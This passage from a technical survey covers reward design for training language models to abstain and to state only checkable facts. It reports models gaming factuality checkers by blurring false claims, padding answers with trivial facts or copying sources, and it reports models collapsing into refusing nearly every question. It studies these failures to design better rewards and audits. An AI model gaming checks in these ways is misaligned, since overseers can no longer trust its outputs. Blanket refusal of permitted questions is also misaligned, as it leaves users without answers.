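On the open-ended problems in MATH, rewarding abstention had no visible effect on Granite. The untrained model abstained in only 0.03% of its responses, so about one in 400 groups of eight responses contained an abstention to reinforce. Jha and colleagues therefore first taught the model to abstain by fine-tuning it on data in which "I don't know" replaced a random 30% of the answers. After reinforcement learning with an abstention reward of −0.5, the model answered 35% of the problems correctly and 26% incorrectly, and abstained on 39%.

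Compared with the untrained model, that halves the errors but lowers the share of right answers by about 11 to 15 points. But the version trained by reinforcement learning alone, with a reward of −0.25, got 66% right and 34% wrong. Compared with that version, teaching abstention reduced right answers by 31 points and errors by 8 points.

### The abstention trap

Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) explain in *KARL* how fixed three-way rewards can make a model abstain too much, even at a moderate threshold. The table shows advantages for groups of eight, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one.

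| Group | Reward for abstaining | Right answer | Wrong answer | Abstention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 wrong, 2 abstain | 0 | – | −0.58 | +1.73 |
| 6 wrong, 2 abstain | −0.9 | – | −0.58 | +1.73 |
| 1 right, 5 wrong, 2 abstain | 0 | +2.12 | −0.71 | +0.71 |
| 3 right, 4 wrong, 1 abstains | 0 | +1.21 | −0.94 | +0.13 |
| 3 right, 4 wrong, 1 abstains | −0.25 | +1.25 | −0.91 | −0.10 |

In the first two rows, dividing by the standard deviation removes the effect of the abstention reward's size, as it does with a small neutral credit, so abstention gains as much with a reward of −0.9 as with 0. The reward's size can change the direction of the update only in groups that also contain right answers. The last two rows show such a group, with about Granite's accuracy on MedMCQA. The update changes sign over the same range of rewards in which Granite's abstention rate jumped.

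Early in training, most groups that affect abstention on hard questions contain only wrong answers and abstentions. Training on them makes abstention more likely before the model has learned to find right answers. Once every output in a group abstains, all the rewards are equal and learning stops.

Gao and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions that people had typed into a search engine. In the run with the smallest batch size, 64, the model soon abstained on every question. With larger batches, accuracy also fell early in training, but the model kept answering some questions.

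Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *To Answer or to Abstain*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions by searching Wikipedia, with no penalty for errors. Even a fixed abstention reward of only 0.05 made it refuse 99.9% of questions, although answering had the higher expected reward whenever the model had more than a 5% chance of being correct. With an abstention reward of 0, the same model learned to answer 49.3% of questions correctly. Refusing takes one step, while a successful search takes several steps that the model has yet to learn.

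The effect of rewarding abstention depended heavily on the model's earlier training. A model first trained on 5,000 example searches from a stronger model refused only 24% of the time when the reward for abstaining was 0.2, and it answered correctly 48.8% of the time. A developer can therefore reduce the risk of excessive refusals by training the model to solve the task before rewarding it for abstaining.

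### Adjusting the reward to each question

Gao and colleagues make the reward for abstaining depend on whether any output in the group is right. If at least one is, right answers get 1, while wrong answers and abstentions get −1. If none is, abstentions get 1 and wrong answers get −1. In the first of two training stages, this rule applies to half of the questions. On the other half, only right answers earn a reward, and everything else gets 0. In the second stage, the group-based rule applies to all questions.

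The table gives results on Natural Questions for two models.

| Training reward | Llama: right | Llama: wrong | Llama: abstained | Qwen: right | Qwen: wrong | Qwen: abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 38.7% | 55.3% | 6.0% | 23.0% | 44.5% | 32.5% |
| Right answers only | 56.3% | 43.7% | 0% | 37.0% | 63.0% | 0% |
| Fixed 1, 0 and −1 | 34.9% | 11.5% | 53.6% | 11.9% | 5.1% | 83.0% |
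| Group-dependent | 42.7% | 16.7% | 40.6% | 26.3% | 24.2% | 49.5% |

The group-dependent reward recovered many right answers but also allowed more errors. If scoring subtracts as much for an error as it adds for a right answer, the group-dependent reward raises Llama's score from 23.4 to 26.0 and lowers Qwen's from 6.8 to 2.1. The fixed reward's high abstention rate can therefore be appropriate, because under a 50% threshold a model should abstain on questions it usually gets wrong.

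Part of the difference comes from an effectively lower threshold. If a model answers a question correctly 10% of the time, at least one of eight answers will be right 57% of the time. In those groups, the group-dependent rule scores an abstention as badly as an error, even though the model would usually be wrong if it answered. In the group with one right answer, five wrong ones and two abstentions, each abstention has an advantage of −0.38 instead of +0.71.

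The balance between the two stages also matters. When Gao and colleagues rewarded only right answers throughout the first stage, Llama stopped abstaining altogether. The second stage could not restore abstention, because no group contained one to reinforce.

Zhang and colleagues instead estimate the model's success rate on each question, *p*₀, before abstention training begins. The starting reward for abstaining is 1 − *p*₀^γ, where γ is a setting between 0 and 1 that they call the "courage" factor. With γ = 1, abstaining earns 0.2 on a question the model solves 80% of the time and 0.8 on one it solves 20% of the time. Errors earn 0, so the model should answer when its success rate is above 50%. A γ of 0.2 lowers that threshold to about 25%.

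If the model refuses more often than the estimates predict during training, the trainer also lowers the reward for refusing towards −1. This has to happen before the model refuses every prompt.

| Training from scratch or after example searches | Reward for abstaining | Right | Refused | Accuracy when answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch | 0 | 49.3% | 1.7% | 50.0% |
| From scratch | Fixed at 0.05 | 0% | 99.9% | 0% |
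| From scratch | Per question, γ = 0.2 | 45.9% | 24.6% | 59.1% |
| After examples | 0 | 55.2% | 1.2% | 55.9% |
| After examples | Fixed at 0.2 | 48.8% | 23.9% | 64.9% |
| After examples | Per question, γ = 0.25 | 50.9% | 22.5% | 66.4% |
| After examples | Per question, γ = 0.2 | 52.9% | 19.2% | 66.2% |

When trained from scratch, the model worked with the per-question reward but refused every question without it. When the model was first trained on the example searches, the per-question reward did only about two points better than a fixed reward at a similar refusal rate. Its main benefit is therefore stability, and it requires an extra pass over the training questions to estimate the success rates.

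### Paying for a useful abstention

Some questions have no answer because they leave out necessary information, such as one that asks for *x*² + *y* but never defines *y*. In *Abstain-R1*, Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model on about 70% answerable and 30% unanswerable questions. The trainer had a label for each question marking it as answerable or unanswerable.

| Output | Answerable question | Unanswerable question |
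|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 1 | – |
| Wrong answer | 0 | 0 |
| "I don't know" with a correct explanation of what is missing | −1 | 1 |
| "I don't know" with a wrong explanation or none | −1 | 0.3 |

A small judge model compares the explanation with a reference, so a generic refusal earns less reward than one that would help the user fix the question.

Abstaining on an answerable question scores below an error, so difficulty alone never makes abstaining the better choice. That depends on how likely the question is to be unanswerable. Suppose the model would solve half of such questions if they were answerable and would correctly explain 80% of the unanswerable ones. Abstaining then earns more once the chance that the question is unanswerable exceeds 64%. Without the penalty for refusing answerable questions, that threshold would be 37%.

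The ablation shows the effect of that penalty.

| Model | Right on answerable questions | Refused answerable questions | Refused unanswerable questions | Refused with correct explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 48.8% | 18.8% | 9.4% | 0.6% |
| Penalty of 0 | 46.1% | 36.2% | 82.4% | 63.8% |
| Penalty of −0.5 | 57.1% | 22.8% | 63.9% | 50.4% |
| Penalty of −1 | 57.2% | 20.4% | 68.1% | 55.1% |

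Without the penalty, the model refused more than a third of the answerable questions. With it, the model refused them about as often as before training, and it still refused about two thirds of the unanswerable questions.

The extra reward for an explanation had a smaller effect. Removing it lowered the share of correct explanations from 55.1% to 50.2%, probably because the model had already learned to write explanations from fine-tuning examples. After reinforcement learning without that fine-tuning, the model refused 65.1% of unanswerable questions but correctly explained only 8.5%.

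Training on unanswerable questions still lowered accuracy on answerable ones. A version trained without unanswerable questions got 67.5% of the answerable ones right, about 10 points more than the full model, but it refused only 4.4% of the unanswerable ones.

### Setting the threshold in the prompt

A fixed reward trains the model to use one threshold for abstaining, although a medical question may call for more caution than a quiz. Stating the penalty for errors in the prompt isn't enough by itself. When Mohamadi and colleagues told 11 frontier models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, that they would lose up to 100 points for an error, the models typically still abstained less than 1% of the time. Training one model on MATH with varying penalties in the prompt worked only slightly better. Its abstention rate changed by 8 percentage points across the range of penalties, compared with 34 percentage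 points between models trained separately for each penalty.

*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) traces an earlier failure of this kind to GRPO's division by the standard deviation of each group's rewards. The earlier method put a target *t* in the prompt and gave errors a reward of −*t*/(1 − *t*), as Kalai and colleagues propose for benchmarks. But in a group with six errors and two abstentions, the division gives each abstention an advantage of +1.73 at every target. Most groups whose rewards differed at all contained only two distinct rewards, so training gave the model little reason to respond to the target.

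Their method, RLEC, leaves out the division, as Dr. GRPO does. In the same group, an abstention then has an advantage of +0.75 at a target of 0.5 and +6.75 at a target of 0.9. The second advantage is large enough for a few high-target questions to dominate an update. RLEC therefore multiplies all rewards for a question by (1 − *t*)^*b*, which leaves the threshold unchanged, and raises *b* from 0 to 1 during training. By the end, an error at a target of 0.9 receives a reward of −0.9 instead of −9, and a right answer receives 0.1.

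When He and colleagues restored the division, the abstention rates at different targets nearly coincided. The choice of *b* mainly affected the course of training. With *b* fixed at 0, the model's abstention rates differed between targets early on but fluctuated sharply, while with *b* fixed at 1 they nearly coincided during training. Accuracy and calibration scores on the test benchmarks were broadly similar for every choice of *b*.

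The training set contained 30,000 mathematics and factual questions, and the evaluation covered eight benchmarks. As the target rose from 0.1 to 0.9, a 4-billion-parameter model's abstention rate rose from about 19% to 49%. Its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%, which was still short of the highest targets. The training reduced the model's ability only slightly: when told to answer everything, it got 57.4% right, compared with 58.2% for a model trained only to give right answers.

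An alternative is to train the model to state a numerical confidence and have a separate program discard answers whose confidence is below the target. In the same tests, this approach balanced right answers, errors and abstentions better than RLEC at 4 billion parameters, but RLEC did better at 30 billion.

### Refusal or calibration

The main objection to rewarding abstention is that it can teach the model to refuse everything, as it did in the runs that ended in total abstention. In the runs that kept answering, accuracy on the answered questions is a simple test of whether the model refused selectively. If it had refused at random, that accuracy would match that of a model that answers everything.

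| Run | Accuracy without abstention training | Abstained after it | Accuracy when answering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues, CRAG, Llama | 60% | 24% | 74% |
| Mohamadi and colleagues, MATH, λ = 10 | 89% | 34% | 96% |
| Jha and colleagues, MedMCQA, Qwen, +0.3 | 67.5% | 41% | 82% |
| Gao and colleagues, fixed reward, Llama | 56% | 54% | 75% |
| Zhang and colleagues, fixed reward of 0.2 | 56% | 24% | 65% |

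In all five runs, the model was more accurate on the questions it answered, so it had learned something about which answers were likely to be wrong. The third comparison is with an untrained model, and the others are with models trained mainly to give right answers.

But a model that abstains selectively can still abstain too often. Mohamadi and colleagues took the puzzle model trained with λ = 1 and asked it each question up to 64 times, stopping once it gave an answer instead of abstaining. Right answers rose from 77.5% to 92.5%, and abstentions fell from 19.5% to 0.5%, so many of the original abstentions were on puzzles the model could solve on another attempt.

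Refusal can also spread to tasks outside the training data. Gao and colleagues trained Llama on factual questions with the fixed three-way reward, then tested it on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks. It abstained 28.1% of the time, and its accuracy fell from 64.3% to 53.4%. On grade-school mathematics, it abstained only 3% of the time and became slightly more accurate. Wei and colleagues found a similarly small effect on grade-school mathematics.

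Calibration did not carry over to every kind of question either. On SimpleQA-Verified, a set of obscure factual questions, the larger RLEC model got 8.3% right when told to answer everything. The results that He and colleagues report at other targets imply that it got only about 9% right when it could choose which questions to answer. It made fewer errors than a model trained only for right answers because it answered less often, but it could not select the questions it would get right. A developer who tracked only the error rate would mistake the drop in errors for calibrated abstention.

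## Scoring answers that mix checkable and uncheckable claims

A model writing a biography can do more than answer or abstain. It can state some facts, leave out others, and word a few so loosely that no source could contradict them. The reward for the whole answer must then account for claims the checker confirmed, claims it refuted and claims it could not settle.

### From an answer to a list of verdicts

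Most factuality rewards follow three steps:

1. A language model splits the answer into short claims, each stating one fact.
2. A search engine or document index returns evidence for each claim.
3. A second model decides whether the evidence supports the claim, refutes it or leaves it unsettled.

*VERISCORE* (2024) describes VeriScore, a widely used checker that extracts only claims it classifies as verifiable and searches the web for each one. Even the project's human annotators marked 42.2% of items as inconclusive. More searching would have settled few of them. When the researchers examined 15 by hand, two were too vague to verify, the full web page confirmed one, and further searches found weak evidence against one of the remaining 12.

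Fact-checkers also disagree about what to call such claims. *AVeriTeC* (2023), a dataset of real-world claims, labels a claim "not enough evidence" when the evidence leaves it partly open. Its instructions note that many fact-checking organizations mark a claim as refuted when they merely find no support for it. *Does Recursive Knowledge Construction Help Agents Verify Consensus Claims in Science?* (2026) argues that labeling every claim "support" or "refute" misclassifies those with incomplete or conflicting evidence. Many rewards still use only two classes, "supported" and "not supported", and so treat unsettled claims like false ones.

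### How the denominator changes the incentive

Let *S*, *R* and *U* be the numbers of supported, refuted and unsettled claims. If each unsettled claim earns a credit *c*, the answer's score is

$$\frac{S+cU}{S+R+U}.$$

Setting *c* to 0 counts unsettled claims as wrong, and setting it to 0.5 gives them half credit. Excluding unsettled claims removes *U* from the denominator, so the score becomes *S*/(*S* + *R*). A stricter rule gives the whole answer 0 if it contains any contradiction and 1 otherwise.

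Suppose an answer has six supported claims, one refuted claim and three unsettled ones. The refuted claim is that a chemist won a certain prize in 1987. The model could replace it with the vaguer "her work attracted attention in the 1980s", which the evidence neither confirms nor refutes. The table compares this change with other ways of changing the answer.

| Answer | Unsettled counts as wrong | Half credit | Unsettled excluded | Any contradiction fails |
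|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0 |
| Refuted claim blurred until unsettled | 0.60 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 1 |
| Refuted claim deleted | 0.67 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 1 |
| Refuted claim corrected | 0.70 | 0.85 | 1.00 | 1 |
| Three unsettled claims deleted | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0 |
| Ten well-documented trivial facts added | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0 |

Making a false claim too vague to check raises the score under every rule except the one that counts unsettled claims as wrong. Under exclusion and the contradiction rule, it raises the score as much as correcting the mistake would.

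Counting unsettled claims as wrong creates a different problem. Deleting the three unsettled claims raises the score from 0.60 to 0.86, even if all three are true. Adding ten trivial facts instead raises it to 0.80. The model therefore learns to prefer well-documented trivia. Training selects for checkability in the same way when a missing verdict counts as a failure.

If a confirmed claim earns 1 and a refuted claim earns 0, no fixed credit *c* for unsettled claims removes both the incentive to be vague and the incentive to state trivialities. In an answer of fixed length, turning a refuted claim into an unsettled one raises the total by *c*, while replacing a true but undocumented claim with a documented triviality raises it by 1 − *c*. These gains add up to 1, so reducing one increases the other. Excluding unsettled claims from the score, which is the claim-level equivalent of masking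 whole outputs, rewards vagueness most in answers that are already mostly right.

Even a credit of 0 for unsettled claims discourages vagueness only if the checker can't settle the vague claim. If the model writes "she worked in chemistry", the evidence will probably support it, and the score will rise to 0.70, as it would for a correction. A statement can also become so vague that the extraction step doesn't list it as a claim, which has the same effect as deleting it.

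### Paying only for supported claims

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, count unsettled claims as wrong. If VeriScore extracts *T* claims from an answer and finds support for *F* of them, the reward is

$$\frac{F}{T+1}+\lambda\log(1+F)+\mu\,\mathbb{1}[\text{the judge prefers the answer to a reference answer}].$$

An answer in the wrong format gets −1 instead. The second term rewards detail, and the third rewards relevance and general quality, as judged by a language model. The main version sets λ to 0 and μ to 0.1. The original VeriScore takes about two minutes per answer, so the researchers ran its steps in parallel and cut this to under five seconds.

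The extra 1 in the denominator prevents division by zero, but it also favours longer answers. An answer whose only claim is supported scores 0.5, while an answer with nine claims, all supported, scores 0.9.

In the worked example, the first term is 6/11, or 0.55, whether or not the model blurs the refuted claim. Adding four irrelevant but well-documented facts would raise it to 10/15, or 0.67. That gain of 0.12 is larger than the 0.10 the answer could lose in the judge's comparison.

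The researchers saw this kind of padding in early experiments. Asked who Leon Wildes was, the model answered that he was an immigration attorney and then gave many correct facts about immigration law. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, which calls the method FactGRPO, gives a similar case from a run without the relevance term. Asked for a biography of the garden designer Diego Suarez, the model said it had no information about him, then described what garden designers do, and received 0.93 for the factual part of its reward.

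Whether a claim counts as supported also depends on the source it is checked against. The reproducibility study rechecked biography claims against the subject's Wikipedia article and found support for only two fifths of those that web search had supported. A reward based on those articles would have scored the rest as wrong.

Checking claims by web search also misses support for some of them. Two of the study's researchers labelled 300 claims without seeing VeriScore's labels. Where their own labels matched, they agreed with VeriScore on 97% of the claims it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected. About a third of those rejected claims had support in the evidence, and a reward that counts such claims as wrong trains the model to leave them out.

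### Penalizing only contradictions

Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) made the opposite choice in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*. Their binary retrieval-augmented reward (Binary RAR) is 0 if the checker finds any contradiction between the answer and the retrieved documents, and 1 otherwise. They instruct the checker not to count missing evidence or omitted information as an error. Unsettled claims therefore don't lower the reward, and "I don't know" earns full reward.

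The researchers stored up to ten relevant web pages for each training question. The system retrieves eight passages that match the model's answer, and a 32-billion-parameter model compares them with the answer in one step, without splitting it into claims.

Adding trivial facts cannot raise this reward, and each extra claim could contradict the documents. If every claim had an independent 5% chance of doing so, an answer with 30 claims would pass 21% of the time and one with 14 claims 49%. The rule therefore favors shorter answers. Training with it cut Qwen3-8B's biographies from an average of 30.0 claims to 13.6, while the number of correct claims barely changed, from 8.8 to 8.6.

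The number of claims without support fell from 21.2 to 5.0 per biography. The model mostly deleted its errors rather than turning them into unsettled claims, since the evaluation counted unsettled claims as wrong. The count would miss statements too vague for the extraction step to pick up, but Chen, Asai and colleagues also tested general answers with AlpacaEval, where a judge model compares responses to everyday requests. The AlpacaEval score hardly changed with Binary RAR, from 54.7 to 53.9, but fell to 42.2 when the reward was the VeriScore result.

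They attribute the lower score to the VeriScore-trained model's habit of adding irrelevant facts and writing general statements that are trivially true. This is the most direct evidence that claim-level rewards produce vague answers, although it rests on examples rather than a measured rate. VeriScore's reward gives no credit for claims the checker can't settle, so the vague statements probably earned reward because they were general enough for the checker to find support.

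On short questions, the model learned to abstain.

| Benchmark and model | Abstained | Wrong | Accuracy when answering |
|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA, before training | about 8% | 71.2% | 22.3% |
| PopQA, after Binary RAR | 55.2% | 26.8% | 40.2% |
| GPQA, before training | about 1% | 50.0% | 49.4% |
| GPQA, after Binary RAR | 27.5% | 28.3% | 60.9% |

PopQA asks about people and things of varying fame, and GPQA contains graduate-level science questions. The figures imply that the share of right answers fell from about 20% to 18% on PopQA and from 49% to 44% on GPQA, a small loss compared with the drop in errors.

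The reward alone would not have preserved those right answers, because a right answer and an abstention both earn 1, which puts the abstention threshold at 100%. A separate penalty, called a KL penalty, keeps the model answering by discouraging it from moving away from its starting behaviour. In an ablation that set the weight of this penalty to 0.001, the model produced very short, uninformative answers. A weight of 0.003 prevented this. The researchers also stopped training when a model's score on any general benchmark fell by more than 10%.

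Another ablation rewarded the share of claims that the documents did not contradict. In the worked example, blurring the claim raises this score from 0.90 to 1.00, and adding ten trivial facts to the original answer would raise it to 0.95. Under this reward, the model learned to write correct but less relevant statements, and its AlpacaEval score fell. A reward that does not penalize unsettled claims can therefore still encourage padding if it is a share of all claims.

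### Leaving unsettled claims out

*Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a method called KLCF. Before training starts, KLCF samples eight answers to each question from the model and checks their claims against Wikipedia. It removes duplicates and unimportant items from the supported claims to make a checklist for the question. It also uses the supported and refuted claims to train a small model that estimates how truthful a claim is, from 0 to 1. It leaves claims labelled "not enough info" out of both the checklist and the small model's training data.

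During reinforcement learning, the system compares each checklist item with the model's answer. Let *C* be the number of items that the answer states correctly, *X* the number it contradicts and *M* the number it omits. The reward combines three scores:

$$\text{recall}=\frac{C}{C+X+M},\qquad \text{precision}=\frac{C}{C+X},\qquad \text{truth}=\text{average truthfulness estimate}.$$

The best version gave them weights of one quarter, one quarter and one half, with extra terms for general quality, length and format.

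A claim outside the checklist does not affect recall or precision. Its credit is a small model's estimate of its truthfulness, whether or not any source could settle the claim. The model learned only from supported and refuted claims, so its estimates for unsettled ones may be unreliable.

The precision score has the same weakness as exclusion. Suppose an answer states five checklist items correctly, contradicts one and omits two. Making the contradictory claim so vague that the item counts as omitted raises precision from 0.83 to 1.00 but leaves recall at 0.625. Correcting the claim raises precision by the same amount and also raises recall to 0.75, so including recall in the score rewards correcting the claim over making it vague.

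The ablation on Qwen2.5-14B shows why the method needs more than one score. LongWiki and LongFact are question sets that require long factual answers. The win rate is the share of answers that a judge preferred to the untrained model's.

| Weights for recall, precision and truth | Recall on LongWiki | Precision on LongWiki | Win rate on LongFact |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.66 | 0.44 | – |
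| 1/3, 2/3, 0 | 0.68 | 0.42 | 95.0% |
| 1/4, 1/4, 1/2 | 0.68 | 0.55 | 94.6% |
| 0, 0, 1 | 0.37 | 0.72 | 36.8% |

Training on the truthfulness estimate alone nearly halved recall because the model left out facts it could have stated. The checklist corrected this, but it contains only facts that the untrained model already produced and that Wikipedia supports. True claims with no Wikipedia coverage never count toward the recall reward.

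All these methods depend on a checker that uses "not enough info" appropriately. *Veri-R1* trains such a checker with a reward of up to 2 for the correct label, up to 1 for overlap between its evidence and the reference evidence, and 1 for correct format. For a correct "support" or "refute", the label reward falls to 1 if the checker misses some of the reference evidence and to 0 if it finds half or less of it. This reduction doesn't apply to "not enough info".

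This makes "not enough info" attractive when evidence is hard to find. Suppose a checker assigns a claim a 60% chance of being supported and a 35% chance of being unsettled. If it finds all the evidence half the time and too little otherwise, "support" earns 0.6 on average for the label and "not enough info" earns 0.7.

Some results fit this incentive to label claims as unsettled. On SciFACT, a set of scientific claims, training raised a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model's accuracy on unsettled claims from 64% to 90%, but its overall accuracy implies it labelled at most half of the other claims correctly. On another dataset, a Llama model's accuracy on unsettled claims fell from 36% to 32%, so the reward does not always favour this label. A checker that overuses the label would hide a writer's errors if unsettled claims are excluded from the score, and would penalize true claims if unsettled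 claims count as wrong.

### What independent reruns found

In October 2026, *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* tested five training methods, first in their original set-ups and then on the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model. FLAME and FactAlign learn from answers collected and rated in advance, while KnowRL, FactGRPO and FAITH score new answers during training. The common test used two sets of long-answer prompts, with answers scored by VeriScore, and two sets of short questions.

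No method fully reproduced its published results. The table shows results from the shared test on 490 biographies. The last column gives no credit for true but irrelevant claims.

| Method | Claims per answer | Supported claims | Precision | Precision with relevance filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 27.6 | 12.0 | 35.1% | 28.3% |
| FLAME | 23.5 | 10.6 | 33.8% | 29.4% |
| FactAlign | 27.1 | 11.7 | 34.3% | 28.4% |
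| KnowRL | 29.8 | 11.3 | 28.1% | 23.7% |
| FactGRPO | 25.4 | 10.1 | 34.2% | 30.1% |
| FAITH | 0.6 | 0.4 | 37.4% | 37.2% |

FAITH has the highest precision because its answers contain less than one claim on average. The only other significant improvement on any of the four test sets was FactGRPO's 1.7-point gain on biographies, measured by a score that combines relevance-filtered precision with the number of supported claims. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, FactGRPO lost about 18 points of accuracy and FAITH lost about 25.

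About two fifths of the long answers from each method that produced them contained supported but irrelevant claims. FactGRPO's reward rose with the number of such claims. But the relevance filter also cut the untrained model's precision by nearly seven points, so the problem existed before training, and the rewards mostly failed to correct it.

The study is weak evidence of how well FactGRPO works at full strength. The researchers trained for 400 steps, about a tenth of the original training, and updated only a small set of added parameters. Precision on biographies rose by 1.1 points, compared with 21.2 in the original work. The researchers also trained each method only once.

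Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Only Say What You Know*, retrained models with either the VeriScore reward or Binary RAR. They measured a combined score for precision and the number of supported claims, averaged over five benchmarks. On Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, each reward changed the score by less than one point. On Llama-3.1-8B, each raised it from 61.5 to about 68.

The Qwen3-8B result conflicts with the large improvement that Chen, Asai and colleagues found on the same model. Differences in training or in the benchmarks may explain the conflict. The combined score does not explain it, because an answer with fewer errors and equally many correct claims should score higher on it. The reruns suggest that these rewards can work but that the gains depend heavily on the model and the set-up.

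The choice of denominator can also mislead evaluators. On 500 factual questions, the accuracy of KnowRL's published model rose from 2.0% to 5.7%, excluding refusals. But its refusal rate rose from 10% to 93%, and its number of right answers fell from nine to two.

### Relevance, detail and coverage terms

If a score based only on supported claims encourages padding, a developer can add terms for other qualities. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues tested this on Llama-3.1-8B. The table gives averages over six benchmarks, with the win rate again measured against the untrained model.

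| Reward | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three (λ = 0.01) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three (λ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

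Training with the detail term but without the relevance term gave the highest factual scores but the worst answers, because the model added correct general statements that had little to do with the question. Adding the relevance term brought the win rate back above 50% and lowered precision by less than two points. The problem of irrelevant statements returned when the detail term had a larger weight.

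The relevance term depends on a judge's single yes-or-no preference, so an answer that already wins the comparison can still gain reward from padding. In the FactGRPO rerun, the term contributed about 0.03 to an average reward of around 0.3. It had no measurable benefit, though the training may have been too short to show one.

A more direct remedy is to give credit only for claims that are both supported and relevant. If irrelevant claims stay in the denominator, adding ten trivial facts in the worked example lowers the score from 0.60 to 0.30. But in the human audit, annotators agreed with 99% of the relevance filter's decisions to keep a claim and only 55% of its decisions to remove one, so training on it would discourage many relevant facts.

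*From Refuse to Richness* (2026) addresses omissions by adding a list of information that a good answer to each question should contain. Deleting a listed claim then lowers the model's score. Models can also exploit such lists. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that a model can satisfy more of the listed criteria while its answers become less accurate, less relevant and wordier, even when the judge applies every criterion correctly.

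A developer can address vague claims by changing the checker's instructions. The claim-checking prompt in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) instructs the judge to score any vague or general claim as not supported. Under that rule, "she worked in chemistry" would no longer earn credit. But the rule also penalizes justified caution. If the sources give only an approximate date, "around 1900" is a better answer than an invented year.

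Luo and colleagues instead train the model to mark each step of its reasoning as reliable or unreliable and to build the final answer mainly from the reliable steps. Before further refinement, this raised the combined score from 65.6 to 69.1 on Qwen3-8B and from 61.5 to 71.8 on Llama-3.1-8B. Each step's training label is based on the share of its claims that VeriScore supports, so the model may learn to treat true but poorly documented knowledge as unreliable.

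A model that answers from supplied documents can use an even simpler method to avoid unsettled claims: copying its sources. The checker can easily support a copied sentence, but that sentence may do little to answer the user's question. *Copying Is Not Grounding* (2026) shows that training on faithfulness scores encourages copying, and that common defences only shift the exploitation elsewhere.

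## Getting a second verdict on some inconclusive outputs

Most of the scoring rules so far assign an inconclusive output a reward without finding out whether it is right. A slower but better judge could often tell. A programmer can read code that timed out, and a stronger model can compare two answers that a rule-based matcher could not parse. Such judges usually cost too much to run on every output, but they can check a sample of the inconclusive ones. A retry is enough for a temporary system fault, so a second judge is useful mainly for outputs that are still inconclusive after a retry.

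### Auditing at random

Suppose the first checker leaves 1,000 outputs without a verdict, and 400 of them are right. The developer sends each one to the second judge with probability *s* = 0.1, so the judge checks about 100 outputs and finds about 40 that are right. Each of those represents ten outputs, so the developer multiplies the count by 1/*s* to get an estimate with an expected value of 400. This method is called inverse-probability weighting.

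The estimate varies with the luck of the draw. Its standard error is √(400(1 − *s*)/*s*), which is 60 for *s* = 0.1.

| Audit probability | Expected audits | Weight of each audited output | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 | 100 | 199 |
| 5% | 50 | 20 | 87 |
| 10% | 100 | 10 | 60 |
| 25% | 250 | 4 | 35 |
| 50% | 500 | 2 | 20 |

Halving the error from 60 to 30 would take about 308 audits, three times as many.

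A good prior guess reduces the noise without extra audits. Let *b* be a guess at an output's reward, made before the audit, and let *r* be the second judge's verdict. The output's reward is then

$$\hat r=b+\frac{I}{s}(r-b)$$

where *I* is 1 if the judge sees the output and 0 otherwise. The average of this reward is *r* whatever the guess. With *b* = 0.4 and *s* = 0.1, an unaudited output gets 0.4, an audited right one gets 6.4, and an audited wrong one gets −3.6. The standard error for the 1,000 outputs falls from 60 to about 46. In effect, *b* is a neutral credit whose bias the audits remove.

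### Why avoiding the first checker stops paying

Under masking or neutral credit, a model can gain by making a weak answer impossible to check. Weighted random audits remove that gain. Suppose a kind of answer is right with probability *a*, and the model rewrites it so that the first checker can never decide. The average reward was *a* before the rewrite and, with *b* = 0, is *s* × *a* × 1/*s* = *a* after it.

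Weighting the audited outputs is essential. Suppose a wrong program has an advantage of −0.5 when the tests judge it. If the program times out instead, and the trainer audits one timeout in ten without weighting and masks the rest, its average advantage is only −0.05, so timing out removes nine tenths of the penalty. Multiplying the audited advantage by ten restores the average to −0.5. Unweighted checks have to be much more frequent. Gupta and Joshi report that Egashira and colleagues, who used a perfect checker on only some training steps, needed it on every second step to prevent a collapse.

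The argument also requires that the model cannot predict which outputs the second judge will review, that every inconclusive output has some chance of review, and that the second judge is accurate. If the judge accepts 20% of sufficiently vague wrong answers, such an answer earns an average reward of 0.2, and the incentive to be vague returns.

The main drawback is noise in individual updates. In the group with three passes, three fails and two inconclusive programs, the judge might check only one of the inconclusive programs and find it correct. With *b* = 0, that program gets a reward of 10, which raises the group mean to 1.625. Each confirmed pass then has an advantage of −0.625, so the update lowers the probability of programs known to be correct. Such errors average out over many groups, but a developer may prefer an audit probability of 25%, which limits the weight to four.

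Dividing by the standard deviation would keep the step small, but it would also undo most of the weighting. In the same group, raising the audited program's reward from 1 to 10 would raise its advantage from +1 to just +2.62. Weighted audits therefore suit a trainer that only subtracts the mean.

The cost of a second verdict depends on whether a human or a model gives it. Suppose each step has 512 outputs, a tenth of them are inconclusive, and the developer audits a quarter of those, or about 13 per step. Over 500 steps, the audits would cost about $12,800 with human reviewers at $2 per verdict, or $64 with a model at one cent per verdict.

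### What the first checker's feedback cannot guarantee

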